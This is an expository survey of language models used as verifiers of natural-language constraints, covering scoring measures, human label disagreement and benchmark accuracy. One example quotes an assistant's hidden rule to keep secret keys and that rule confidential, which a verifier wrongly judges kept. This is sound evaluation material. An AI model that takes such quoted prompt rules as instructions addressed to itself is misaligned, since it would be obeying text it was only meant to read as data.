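# Language models as verifiers of natural-language constraints: accuracy, bias, consistency and the effects of their errors

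## What it means for a model to judge whether a statement holds

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text how to continue a text. People now also use these models to check whether statements hold. A developer may want to know whether a chatbot's reply stays under a word limit, gives the right starting dose of a drug, or keeps a confidential instruction confidential. Reading thousands of replies by hand is slow and expensive, so the developer asks a second model and treats its answer as a truth value. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", a term that also covers marking essays out of ten and picking the better of two replies. In the narrowest form, the model receives one statement and one body of material, and answers whether the statement holds of the material.

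A *constraint* is a requirement in ordinary language that a text, plan or action either satisfies or does not. The *verifier* is the language model that judges whether the constraint is satisfied. The *context* is the material it judges the constraint against, and the *verdict* is its answer. Scoring verdicts also requires *reference labels*, the answers that count as correct, which usually come from people. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) defines the task as a function that takes a context and a single constraint and returns 1 (satisfied) or 0 (not satisfied).

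### One short text and three constraints

*MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a test set for verifiers with 141 instructions and 653 constraints, includes a short example. The instruction asks for two grammatical sentences without the letter "e", and the response is: "Sunlight glows on a still pond. A fox hops near a lone tree." The three constraints are that the response has exactly two sentences, avoids the letter "e", and uses correct grammar and word usage. The reference labels are yes, no and yes. Only the second sentence breaks the rule against "e", in the words "near", "lone" and "tree".

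A verifier that answers yes on the second constraint commits a *false acceptance*. If it answers no on the first or the third, it commits a *false rejection*. Together, the three constraints form a *rubric*, a list of constraints whose verdicts are combined into a score. The fox text scores two thirds if the score is the share of constraints it satisfies, but it fails under the rule in *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), where an output passes only if the answer to every check is yes.

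Most contexts are longer than this. Peng and colleagues collected research reports that average 7,100 tokens (word pieces) and records of coding agents at work that average 49,400. In a condensed example of theirs, an assistant has hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys and never to mention that rule. A user asks for a key, and the assistant declines, explaining that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The constraint is that the assistant avoids quoting or paraphrasing its hidden instructions. The verifier answered yes because the assistant had refused to reveal secrets, but the refusal broke the constraint by paraphrasing the rule.

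### How a verdict comes about

Lee and colleagues prompt a model with an instruction, the response to it and a list of constraints. They tell the model to judge each constraint independently, to use only the material in the prompt, and to give no credit for fluency or style where the response violates a constraint. The model must answer in a fixed format that software can read.

Studies differ in whether the model reasons before giving its verdict. In *The Ability of Large Language Models to Evaluate Constraint-Satisfaction in Agent Responses*, Madmoni, Zait and colleagues (2024) had models reason step by step, write out any arithmetic and finish with yes or no, which a pattern-matching script then extracted. *SLMJury* (2026) compares a quick verdict, for which the model gets ten tokens, with a reasoned one, for which it gets 8,192. Models that always reason before they answer use up the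 ten tokens without reaching a verdict.

One can also skip the written answer and read a probability. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, add up the probability on all tokens that amount to "yes" and divide by the total on "yes" and "no" tokens together:

p(yes) = P(yes tokens) / [P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)]

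If the model puts 0.60 on "Yes", 0.10 on "yes", 0.20 on "No" and the rest elsewhere, the probability of yes among the yes and no answers is 0.70/0.90, or about 0.78. Recording only a yes or no discards the size of that probability, so 0.51 and 0.99 can produce the same verdict. This seems to reduce accuracy. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that a probability-weighted average of the possible judgments was more accurate than the single most likely judgment in 92 of 120 cases.

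But the verdict can depend heavily on where in the output one reads the probability. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, asked five small open models which of two responses was better and told them to answer with one character. Three of the models would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs, depending on the model. When forced to choose at that point, they almost always picked the response shown first. Their choice flipped on 89.7% of these pairs when the two responses swapped places, compared with 47.5% when the models could write out their answers. Accuracy hardly changed, since the models were near chance on these pairs either way. A yes/no question about one text has no first and second response, so the effect does not carry over directly, but a forced "yes" may also be unreliable when the model was about to write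 something else.

When the probability is read after the reasoning, the model has already committed to a verdict in its written reasoning. As *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) puts it, the verdict token "transcribes that commitment rather than deciding it", so a probability of 0.99 for that token is a poor measure of how close the decision was.

Verdicts also differ in how many values they allow. Peng and colleagues chose yes/no because people can label it reproducibly, whereas a graded scale needs its own design and more subjective calibration. Lee and colleagues add "partial", for clear evidence that a text meets part of a constraint. It is not obvious when a text has met enough of a constraint to count as partial. For example, one of the two sentences about the pond and the fox avoids the letter "e", but the reference label is still no.

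### Neighbouring tasks

One line of code can check whether a text contains the letter "e", so that constraint needs no language model. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduces IFEval, a benchmark built from requirements that a program can check, with 25 types of requirement and around 500 prompts. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the program's settings for a request for a blog post of at least 400 words, which are a relation ("at least") and a number (400). Such a program returns the same answer every time. However, *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) reports that executable checks exist in every field it examined but apply to few items outside code and mathematics. Most press releases, for instance, state no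 figure that a company filing could confirm. Correct word usage, the third constraint on the fox text, also needs a reader to judge it.

Judging whether a statement holds is different from comparing two responses. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, call the comparison pairwise evaluation and the assessment of each response on its own pointwise evaluation. One response can win a comparison even when both break the constraint, so a model could rank responses well and still be poor at telling whether either satisfies it. Results on comparisons are therefore only indirect evidence of how well a model judges single statements.

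Checking whether a text satisfies a constraint is different from checking whether the text is true of the world. The test set of Madmoni and colleagues contains meal plans, daily schedules and workouts, with constraints such as at least 150 grams of protein a day. The verifier takes the protein figure beside each food as given and adds the figures up, so a plan full of wrong nutritional values can still satisfy its constraint. It does not take a headline figure of 150 grams a day as given, because it can check that total against the items below. Fact-checking has a similar format, but its aim is to use evidence to decide whether a claim is true. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), the model receives a claim with evidence documents and answers supported, refuted, not enough evidence or conflicting evidence.

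This last boundary is not strict. In MCJudgeBench, 99 of the 653 constraints have the type "factuality/rationality". For these, the verifier has to judge correctness or plausibility from what it knows beyond the input.

### From textual entailment to rubrics

The task predates the models that now perform it. From 2005, a series of public challenges asked systems to decide whether one text entails another. The guidelines for the Text Analysis Conference's *7th Textual Entailment Challenge @ TAC 2011* (2011) repeat the standard definition that a text T entails a hypothesis H when people who read T would ordinarily conclude that H is very probably true. Background knowledge may support the inference, but it must not establish H without T. A similar condition applies to rubric grading. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) observe in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* that the rubric, context and response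 together define the correct label, which should not be recoverable from the rubric alone.

The definition of textual entailment has to be looser than logical entailment. *Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives counterexamples to each logical definition it considers. A self-contradictory text strictly implies every statement, yet no reader would draw those conclusions from it. Conversely, an ordinary reader told that most passengers survived a crash would infer that some died, although the report would still be true if everyone had lived. The paper's own definition replaces what a reader would infer with what a reader would be *justified* in inferring, which changes what a reference label records. Anyone who labels constraints today has to choose between the same two standards.

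The task became known as natural language inference once it had three possible answers: text A entails statement B, contradicts it, or leaves it open. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, produced 570,152 sentence pairs by showing people a photo caption and asking for three more captions, one definitely true of the same photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were, in that order, that there are animals outdoors, that some puppies are running to catch a stick, and that the pets are sitting on a couch. Tying the captions to the same photo mattered because the statement that a boat sank in the Pacific contradicts the statement that a boat sank in the Atlantic only if both are about the same boat.

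A yes/no constraint combines "contradicts" and "leaves open" into a single no. When Bowman and colleagues merged their labels that way, a system that always gave the more common answer scored 66%. Some rubric graders keep the two separate. The prompt in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) offers four verdicts (meets, partially meets, missing, contradicts), three of which closely match Bowman and colleagues' labels.

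Researchers moved from inference to grading when they began to split instructions into separate questions. *InFoBench* (2024) split 500 instructions into 2,250 questions and scored models by the requirements they met. Models trained for natural language inference could not simply be reused for grading. *Alice* (2026), a German benchmark for scoring short school answers, required judging when meeting one level of a rubric implies meeting a lower one, and ready-made inference models repeatedly got this wrong. They had been trained on sentences that describe how things are, whereas rubric levels describe what a student must do. The project switched to GPT-4o-mini, a general language model, and prompted it with a custom definition of entailment.

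### What verdicts are for, and how to score them

Verdicts have three main uses. In measurement, the share of yes verdicts is a model's reported pass rate. In selection, a system generates many candidates and keeps the ones the verifier accepts. In training, a yes verdict produces a reward, and the model being trained, called the *policy*, shifts towards whatever is rewarded. The same error rate can cause quite different problems in each use, which is one reason to distinguish the two kinds of error from the start.

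The *example verifier* is an invented case that illustrates the measures. It judges 1,000 constraints, of which 850 are satisfied. This proportion is realistic, since 85% of the reference labels in MCJudgeBench (555 of 653) are yes.

| | Yes verdict | No verdict | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfied | 816 | 34 | 850 |
| Constraint not satisfied | 90 | 60 | 150 |
| Total | 906 | 94 | 1,000 |

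*Sensitivity* is the share of satisfied constraints that the verifier accepts, and *specificity* is the share of unsatisfied ones that it rejects. *Accuracy* is the share of all verdicts that are right. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and *Youden's J* is their sum minus one. The last column below shows the results for a verifier that always answers yes.

| Measure | Calculation | Example verifier | Always yes |
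|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 816 / 850 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Specificity | 60 / 150 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | (816 + 60) / 1,000 | 87.6% | 85.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | (0.96 + 0.40) / 2 | 68% | 50% |
| Youden's J | 0.96 + 0.40 − 1 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Cohen's kappa | see below | about 0.43 | 0.00 |

The example verifier's accuracy of 87.6% is only slightly higher than the 85% it would get by approving everything. It lets through 60% of the violations, but accuracy hides this because violations are rare. The problem also occurs outside invented examples. Collot and colleagues describe two judges tested on 1,000 items, of which 8.3% were violations. One caught 76% of the violations and correctly approved 85% of the other items, while the second caught 57% and approved 92%. The second judge has higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (0.81 against 0.75).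 Violations are the "positive" class here, as is common in safety work, which swaps sensitivity and specificity but doesn't change balanced accuracy or J. Balanced accuracy gives both classes equal weight, which is itself a choice, and someone for whom false alarms are very harmful might reasonably prefer the second judge.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement between two raters beyond what their overall yes and no rates would produce by chance. In the example, the verifier's answer is yes for 90.6% of constraints and the reference label is yes for 85%. Two raters answering independently at those rates would agree 0.906 × 0.85 + 0.094 × 0.15 = 78.4% of the time. Actual agreement is 87.6%, so kappa is (0.876 − 0.784) / (1 − 0.784), about 0.43. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found kappa-like coefficients near zero or below despite high raw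 agreement.

Kappa still depends on the proportion of constraints that are satisfied. If the example verifier keeps the same sensitivity and specificity but judges 500 satisfied and 500 unsatisfied constraints, kappa falls to 0.36 and accuracy to 68%. With 980 satisfied out of 1,000, accuracy rises to 94.9% and kappa falls to 0.22. Balanced accuracy and J do not change, which is the main reason Collot and colleagues recommend them. They also object that kappa measures consistency with another rater, and that correcting for chance is irrelevant once the truth is known. This second objection is sound, but only if the reference labels are correct.

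## What the correct verdict is when people disagree

The people who supply reference labels often disagree about whether a statement holds. Some of that disagreement comes from carelessness. For example, someone might read "A guitarist is playing in a band" and then click "definitely incorrect" for the statement that some people are performing, a mistake they would correct on a second look.

Other disagreements remain after people reconsider their answers. One photo caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the statement to check is that she is listening to music. The caption leaves open whether anything is playing. Some people answer yes because they assume she probably is listening to music, while others go only by the text. One more sentence of context could settle the disagreement. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* points out that the missing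 information can also concern what a speaker meant.

More context does not always resolve a disagreement. Another caption describes a person gliding at sunrise with a huge parachute, and the statement is that the person is "falling to safety". The statement seems to hold if the phrase means coming down safely, but nothing in the caption supports it if the phrase means escaping from danger. Even someone who had watched the whole flight and seen no danger would have to choose between the two meanings.

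Only the slip is noise that asking more people would remove. Asking more people about the headphones would show how many make the assumption, and asking more about the parachute would show how many favour each meaning. A verifier that disagrees with the majority on either of those two captions has not necessarily made a mistake.

### A hundred labels for one item

Both captions come from ChaosNLI, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) introduced in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. The dataset has 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For about two thirds of the items, annotators judged whether a text entails a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Nie and colleagues picked these items because only three of the five original annotators had agreed on them. For the rest, annotators chose which of two hypotheses better explains how one event led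 to another.

Nie and colleagues expected careful workers to disagree, so they could not use agreement between workers to check whether they were being careful. Instead, they tested workers on items where more than 95% of an earlier group had given the same answer. About 40% of applicants for the entailment items failed the entry test. Those who stayed got around 92% of the check items right, and an error rate of about 8% cannot produce the 50–50 split on the parachute caption. When 100 new workers labelled 200 items from each part of the dataset, their answers also split in nearly the same way as those of the first 100. The average distance between the two groups' distributions was 0.04 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, while no model of the time came closer than 0.2 to the human distribution.

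The extra labels often changed the majority label. Three of the first five annotators had said that the headphones caption entails listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". Among the relabelled items, which were selected for low agreement, the majority label changed for 25% of those from the corpus of Bowman and colleagues and 32% of those from MNLI, a broader collection. The changed items make up only about 4% and 5% of the full sets.

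A majority label can hide a close split. In one item, the text describes some men going out for a drink and, in admiring terms, a tall blonde woman at the bar. The statement to be checked is that the men did not appreciate her figure. Of 100 people, 56 chose "contradiction" and 44 chose "neither". If the reference label is "contradiction", a verifier that answers "neither" scores zero, the same as one that answers "entailment", which nobody chose.

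The majority label also depends on which annotators are asked. If a population splits 55–45 on a yes/no question, the majority of a random panel of five will choose the population's minority answer 41% of the time, and the majority of a panel of 100 will do so about 13% of the time. In ChaosNLI, the majority labels from two separate groups of 100 annotators matched on 86% of the MNLI items, so it would be unreasonable to expect a verifier to score 100% against the first group's majority.

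Fragile labels do not explain all of the models' errors, however. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine more recent models on 1,000 of the MNLI items, and their majority vote matched the human majority on 72.0%. That is well below the 86%, though the comparison is rough because the two figures come from different samples. Models also do better when more people agree on the label. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), where five people labelled each item, a model's yes/no verdict matched the winning label 93% of the time when all five agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 75.5% when only two did.

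### Human agreement as a ceiling

A common approach is to treat the rate at which two people agree as the most that can be expected of a model. *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents look for flaws in real software design proposals and suggest fixes, reports both how often people agree with each other and how often a model agrees with them. Each criterion tests whether the agent raised a point that the project's own experts had raised. Two human reviewers independently judged 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them, with a kappa of 0.75. A single model verdict agreed with a reviewer's on 89.9% of criteria on average, with a kappa of 0.74.

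Replacing one reviewer with a model changes about as many verdicts as replacing that reviewer with the other. The two reviewers agree with each other 89.6% of the time, but a verifier's average agreement with them can be higher. Where they disagree, any yes/no answer matches exactly one of them, so a verifier that matched the reviewers wherever they agree would average 89.6% plus half of the remaining 10.4%, or 94.8%. The benchmark's full panel, which takes the majority of nine verdicts from three models, reached 92.4% agreement with one reviewer and 89.7% with the other.

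Despite the equal agreement, the panel was also stricter than the reviewers. It accepted 22.4% of the criteria, while they accepted 27.7% and 32.3%. On the 763 criteria where the reviewers agreed, the panel matched them 95.8% of the time, and all 32 mismatches were false rejections. The published rates imply that the reviewers jointly accepted 211 of the 763, so the panel rejected 15% of the satisfied criteria (a sensitivity of 0.85) and accepted none of the other 552 (a specificity of 1.00). The prompt may be partly responsible, because it tells the models to give no credit for partial coverage and never to infer what an agent left unstated.

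*TraceDance* (2026), which grades the behaviour of AI agents, found the opposite bias. Its panel of models agreed with people on pass or fail in 81.0% of 84 cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But every model on the panel gave higher average scores than people did. In both studies, replacing human graders with models would change the pass rate, and the agreement figures alone don't show this.

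High agreement can also come from careful selection of the questions. SLR-Eval revised, split, merged or dropped 412 of its 1,709 draft criteria before any grading, and RuVerBench, a test set for rubric verifiers, excludes ambiguous items. This is sensible for measuring competence on clear questions, but the resulting agreement is weak evidence of how much agreement to expect on a rubric that hasn't been revised or filtered in this way.

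### When the grading rules are silent

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) examines a gap in the grading rules. Three qualified examiners and 26 language models graded the same 15 essay answers from a mock Thai bar examination. All of them had the question, the reference answer and the official grading regulation. They gave scores out of ten rather than yes/no verdicts, but the disagreement was over whether the reasoning was good, a criterion that a yes/no rubric could easily include.

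The regulation allows 0 to 1 points for a correct conclusion with unusable reasoning and 7 to 8 points for a correct conclusion with good reasoning. It has no rule for a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. In one such answer, the candidate correctly concluded that a seller could demand payment for refrigerators, and discussed good faith. But the candidate cited only Section 1023, the general rule, and not Section 1023/1, the good-faith exception that decides the case. Examiner A gave the answer 1 point, B gave 7 and C gave 8. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro gave 5.5, 6 and 5.5. All three models named the missing section in their justifications, so the disagreement was about how much the omission matters.

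Three of the 15 answers had this gap. Examiner A gave them 1, 1 and 2 points, while B and C gave them between 6 and 8. On the other 12 answers, the examiners agreed with each other about as well as those three models did. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among raters beyond chance, was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the models. On all 15 answers, it was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the models.

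None of the 26 models consistently reproduced examiner A's reading of the rules. Twenty-two averaged at least 5 points on the three contested answers, and three averaged between 3 and 5. GPT-5.4 Nano came closest to A with an average of 2.33, but it gave one of the answers 5.5. Size, vendor and price made no difference. Akarajaradwong and colleagues add that the usual way of choosing a verifier would make this worse. If a developer picks the model that agrees most with the examiners' average, which B and C dominate, the developer will discard any model that reads the rules as A does.

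"Converged on the majority reading" slightly overstates the result. Only 16 of the 26 models averaged within the 6 to 8 points that B and C gave, and several took a middle position that no examiner held. The study is also small. The minority is one person, on three answers to one question, so we can't tell how common A's reading is among Thai examiners. But the study does show that models can agree closely with each other on a question that divides qualified people, so their agreement is poor evidence that a question has only one answer.

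### Whether a verifier should pick a reading

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* that this is a general problem. They define ambiguity collapse as a model settling on one interpretation of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally negotiate its meaning. "Harmful", for example, can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even emotional harm has borderline cases. In one of their examples, an Iowa school district used ChatGPT in 2023 to screen its library catalogue for books depicting "sex acts", the term in a new state law.

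People and institutions also settle meanings all the time, but Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons to treat models differently. The same model answers an enormous number of queries, which spreads its default reading widely. Users tend to accept its answer as final, whereas they might dispute a person's. And a court or a medical body usually records its reasoning and the names of those responsible, which makes an appeal possible.

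A decision procedure seems to need one answer even when people disagree. A book stays on the shelf or is removed, a candidate passes or fails, and a training reward has to be a number. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept much of this, noting that models often have to select one interpretation to be useful. But the need for one answer doesn't settle who should choose the interpretation. The Thai Bar Council could decide whether omitting the decisive section caps an answer at 1 point or costs 2 points, and write this into the regulation. Examiners and models would then apply a rule whose author is known. The hard part is noticing that a choice is needed, and the bar-exam results suggest that a panel of models may give no sign of it.

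### Grading against a behaviour specification

The question matters in practice to AI companies, some of which publish long documents on how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole of OpenAI's Model Spec, a user's request and an OpenAI model's response. Each had to label the response compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two of them agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42.

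Zhang and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to different readings of the principles. They wrote the requests to force a trade-off between two legitimate values, so agreement on everyday requests is probably higher. The results still depend heavily on how the verdicts are combined. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, the three graders found fault by majority vote with all five models' responses in 9.7% of cases. This rises to 49.4% if one grader's objection is enough.

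Other studies find that the result depends on the choice of grader. In *SpecEval* (2025), which covers specifications from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most lenient grader and GPT-4.1 the strictest. *BMMS* (2026) reports that GPT-4o violated hard constraints in its own developer's specification on 35.0%, 22.5% or 42.5% of 40 probes, depending on the grader. The ranking of the tested models hardly changed, though, so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single violation rate.

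*BMMS* also shows how a disagreement can arise before any verifier judges anything. To grade a specification, one first has to break it into single constraints, and some constraints lost a qualifying clause in this step. One kept a prohibition but dropped the exemption for cases where obeying it would enable a more severe harm. A verifier can then correctly judge that a response breaks the constraint even though the response complies with the specification.

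### Four ways to set the reference label

When people disagree, the reference label could be, for example, the majority vote, an expert's ruling, the distribution of people's answers, or the set of all defensible answers. The choice can change which verifier looks better.

In an invented version of the refrigerator case, the constraint is that the answer applies the good-faith exception, and the candidate describes the exception without citing its section. Of 100 qualified people who must say yes or no to whether this meets the constraint, 55 say yes and 45 say no. The examining board rules that it does not. A *firm* verifier gives yes a probability of 0.95, so its verdict is yes, while a *hesitant* one gives yes 0.48, so its verdict is no.

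| Reference label | Value here | Firm verifier | Hesitant verifier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes | Right | Wrong | Firm |
| Expert ruling | No | Wrong | Right | Hesitant |
| Distribution | 0.55 yes | Off by 0.40 | Off by 0.07 | Hesitant |
| All defensible answers | Yes and no | Right | Right | Tie |

A majority vote takes little effort and works well when most disagreements are slips. An expert ruling suits a rule that somebody has the authority to interpret, but the Thai examiners were all experts, so someone still has to decide whose ruling counts. Nie and colleagues favour the distribution of judgments for tasks that aim to describe how people understand language. The distribution records the judgments of the 45 dissenters, but it also counts their slips, and a filter or a reward still needs a cut-off.

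The last row of the table depends on information that a yes/no form does not collect. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, propose asking each rater to mark every answer they find reasonable. Suppose 30 of the 100 people would mark only yes, 20 only no, and 50 both. If the 50 split evenly when forced to choose, the result is 55–45. Yes is acceptable to 80 people and no to 70, so both answers are defensible if the threshold is half of the raters. But the same 55–45 result could come from 55 people who accept only yes and 45 who accept only no. Then only yes meets the threshold, and the firm verifier does better. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such cases, even if no rater makes a mistake. Adding a "maybe" option for raters who find both answers reasonable solves the problem.

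They also show the effect on real ratings of toxic comments, where one of the recorded answers was "not toxic or hard to say". If nobody who gave that answer would also have accepted "toxic", Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same allow-or-suppress decision as the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% of them would have accepted it, the figures are 55% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 84% for Mistral Small. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scores higher on agreement with the majority label in both cases. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and nine models, and finds that validation with forced choices can select a verifier that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected with the fuller ratings.

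Accepting every defensible answer as correct gives no guidance on contested items, so a verifier could always favour the lenient reading of them without being marked wrong. A developer who cares which reading the verifier applies has to write that reading into the constraint.

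## How accurate verdicts are, by kind of constraint

When a constraint is clear enough for careful people to agree on, the best language models judge it about as accurately as trained annotators do. The main evidence is RuVerBench, a test set that Peng and colleagues built and used to test 18 models. Each of its 2,458 items pairs one constraint with a text to check. The text comes from a research report in 1,615 items and from a coding agent's records in the other 843.

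Two groups of people, one hired and one internal, labelled every item independently and agreed on 90.4% of them. Peng and colleagues rechecked and settled each disagreement. Against the final labels, the two groups averaged a balanced accuracy of 94.5% on reports and 90.5% on coding records, while the best models reached 94.7% and 89.4%.

This comparison favours the people, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer became the reference label. The averages also don't show the gap between the groups. On coding records, the hired group scored 94.8% and the internal group 86.2%, so the best model was more accurate than the internal group but clearly less accurate than the hired group.

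The tables show balanced accuracy in percent for the four strongest models and one small open model, Qwen3.5-9B. The overall score is the average of the four category scores.

| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | 95.6 | 94.6 | 93.6 | 95.1 | 91.7 |
| Numbers | 93.8 | 90.4 | 91.9 | 93.3 | 90.6 |
| Logic | 95.7 | 92.8 | 91.2 | 86.4 | 83.9 |
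| Facts | 93.8 | 91.0 | 90.3 | 91.0 | 86.3 |
| Overall | 94.7 | 92.2 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.1 |

| Coding records | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 84.7 | 82.7 | 86.5 | 86.4 | 71.5 |
| Planning | 83.7 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 92.6 | 74.0 |
| Tools | 90.3 | 85.8 | 81.8 | 89.7 | 74.0 |
| Rules | 87.3 | 87.3 | 89.0 | 88.9 | 66.8 |
| Overall | 86.5 | 84.3 | 85.0 | 89.4 | 71.6 |

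On reports, 15 of the 18 models score highest on format. Most models do worse on facts and on logic, which covers chains of reasoning and implicit conditions. GPT-5.4 scores almost nine points lower on logic than on format.

Coding records separate the models much more than reports do. Qwen3.5-9B is 6.6 points behind the best model on reports and 17.8 behind on coding. The coding records are about seven times as long, and the evidence may be spread across several tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. Small differences between the coding categories mean little, though, because only 145 of the coding constraints are violated. Planning and tools have about 90 items each, so each has about 15 violations if violations are equally common in every category. One more missed violation would then lower the category score by about three points.

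### Partial evidence and added requirements

Peng and colleagues also read the wrong verdicts of leading models alongside the models' justifications. They describe two main kinds of failure.

In *partial satisfaction*, the verifier treats evidence for part of a constraint as evidence for all of it. One constraint required a table row about a paper by Domian and co-authors to include the study's title, the F-test and industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B accepted the row because it gave the market, the study period and the main conclusion, none of which the constraint required. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake with a constraint that required a coding agent to combine similar tests into a single test that runs on several inputs. The model accepted the agent's work because some tests had this form, although repetitive ones remained.

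In *requirement expansion*, the verifier adds a condition that the constraint does not contain. For example, annotators judged that one report met a constraint by describing GitHub's filters for code that matches public code. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected the report because it did not explicitly call the filters a necessary mitigation measure. Requirement expansion leads to false rejections, whereas partial satisfaction leads to false acceptances.

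Some errors fit neither description well. For example, one constraint required the agent's visible output to be in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the output matched the language of the user's prompt, in effect replacing the constraint with a different rule.

A model can be strict in one domain and lenient in another, so a developer can't rely on the same model to be strict everywhere. GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory on coding records but tended to accept near-matches on reports. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps on coding records but was strict about facts and formatting on reports.

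Peng and colleagues report that the errors of Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 overlap by 16.1% on reports and 20.6% on coding records. They conclude that errors depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the item. But even 16.1% is well above chance. If two models each erred independently on 8% of items, both would be wrong on about 4% of the items that either got wrong.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found much more overlap in errors. It compared low-cost language models with two classifiers that return probabilities without written reasoning. Where the classifiers were most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time for one classifier and 86.5% for the other, compared with about half if the errors were independent. Most of the test sets used graded scales, and some of the shared "errors"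 may reflect unwritten conventions that the human raters followed.

### How the choice of items changes the score

*RubricEval* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a different test set, gives much lower figures. Balanced accuracy on its harder items ranges from 55.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 84.8% for o3, with GPT-5.1 at 72.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 83.0%. Length is unlikely to explain the difference, because the texts are chatbot replies, which are usually far shorter than a coding record. Much of the difference comes from how the items were selected.

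Pan and colleagues had four models judge 20,685 constraints from existing test sets and discarded every constraint on which all four agreed. The four models then judged the remaining constraints again, one at a time. The 2,034 constraints on which they now agreed became the easy part. For the rest, o3 and DeepSeek-R1 read the four models' arguments and gave their own verdicts. Where these two agreed, their answer became the reference label and the constraint went into the hard part, which has 1,452 constraints, or 7% of the original number.

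Every hard item was therefore misjudged by at least one of the four models, so their average accuracy on those items in that round could not exceed 75%, however good they are in general. In a later experiment on a sample of the items, GPT-4.1, one of the four, scored 95.7% on the easy ones, whose labels it had helped to set, and 63.2% on the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which ranked last, was also one of the four, and o3, which ranked first, had helped to write the labels, so the ranking is poor evidence about these three models. Gemini 3 Pro had neither role, so its score is easier to interpret.

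A verifier's overall accuracy can be much higher than its accuracy on the most disputed constraints. If it is right on 60% of the most disputed 7% of constraints and on 97% of the others, its overall accuracy is 94.4%.

The hard labels are also less certain. When two people checked 160 items from both parts, their answers matched the reference labels on 85.0%. A verifier that always agreed with those people would score only about 85%, so o3 and Gemini 3 Pro may be close to the highest score the labels allow. Models also often disagree on the same items that people disagree on. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), three models and three human experts judged 4,052 items about financial reports. The models disagreed on 616 of these, and the experts also disagreed on 60.2% of those 616.

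RuVerBench has the opposite bias because it leaves out ambiguous or unverifiable constraints, roughly 6% of the original set. Its figures are therefore the better guide to accuracy on clearly written constraints. The hard part of RubricEval is more useful for finding differences between verifiers that agree on nearly everything else.

### Newer models and access to the evidence

The models in both test sets date from spring 2026 or earlier. *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) includes more recent ones. Its test set has 2,464 constraints on the spreadsheets, slides and documents that AI agents produced for 24 investment-banking tasks. Two bankers judged every constraint, agreeing on 92.1%, and a senior reviewer settled the labels. Dücker and colleagues built the verifier, Gandalf, which lets a language model open the files and run code before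 it answers. The following rates are calculated from their error counts.

| Model in Gandalf | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.2% | 86.2% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.5% | 95.5% | 93.0% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 83.7% | 97.3% | 90.5% |

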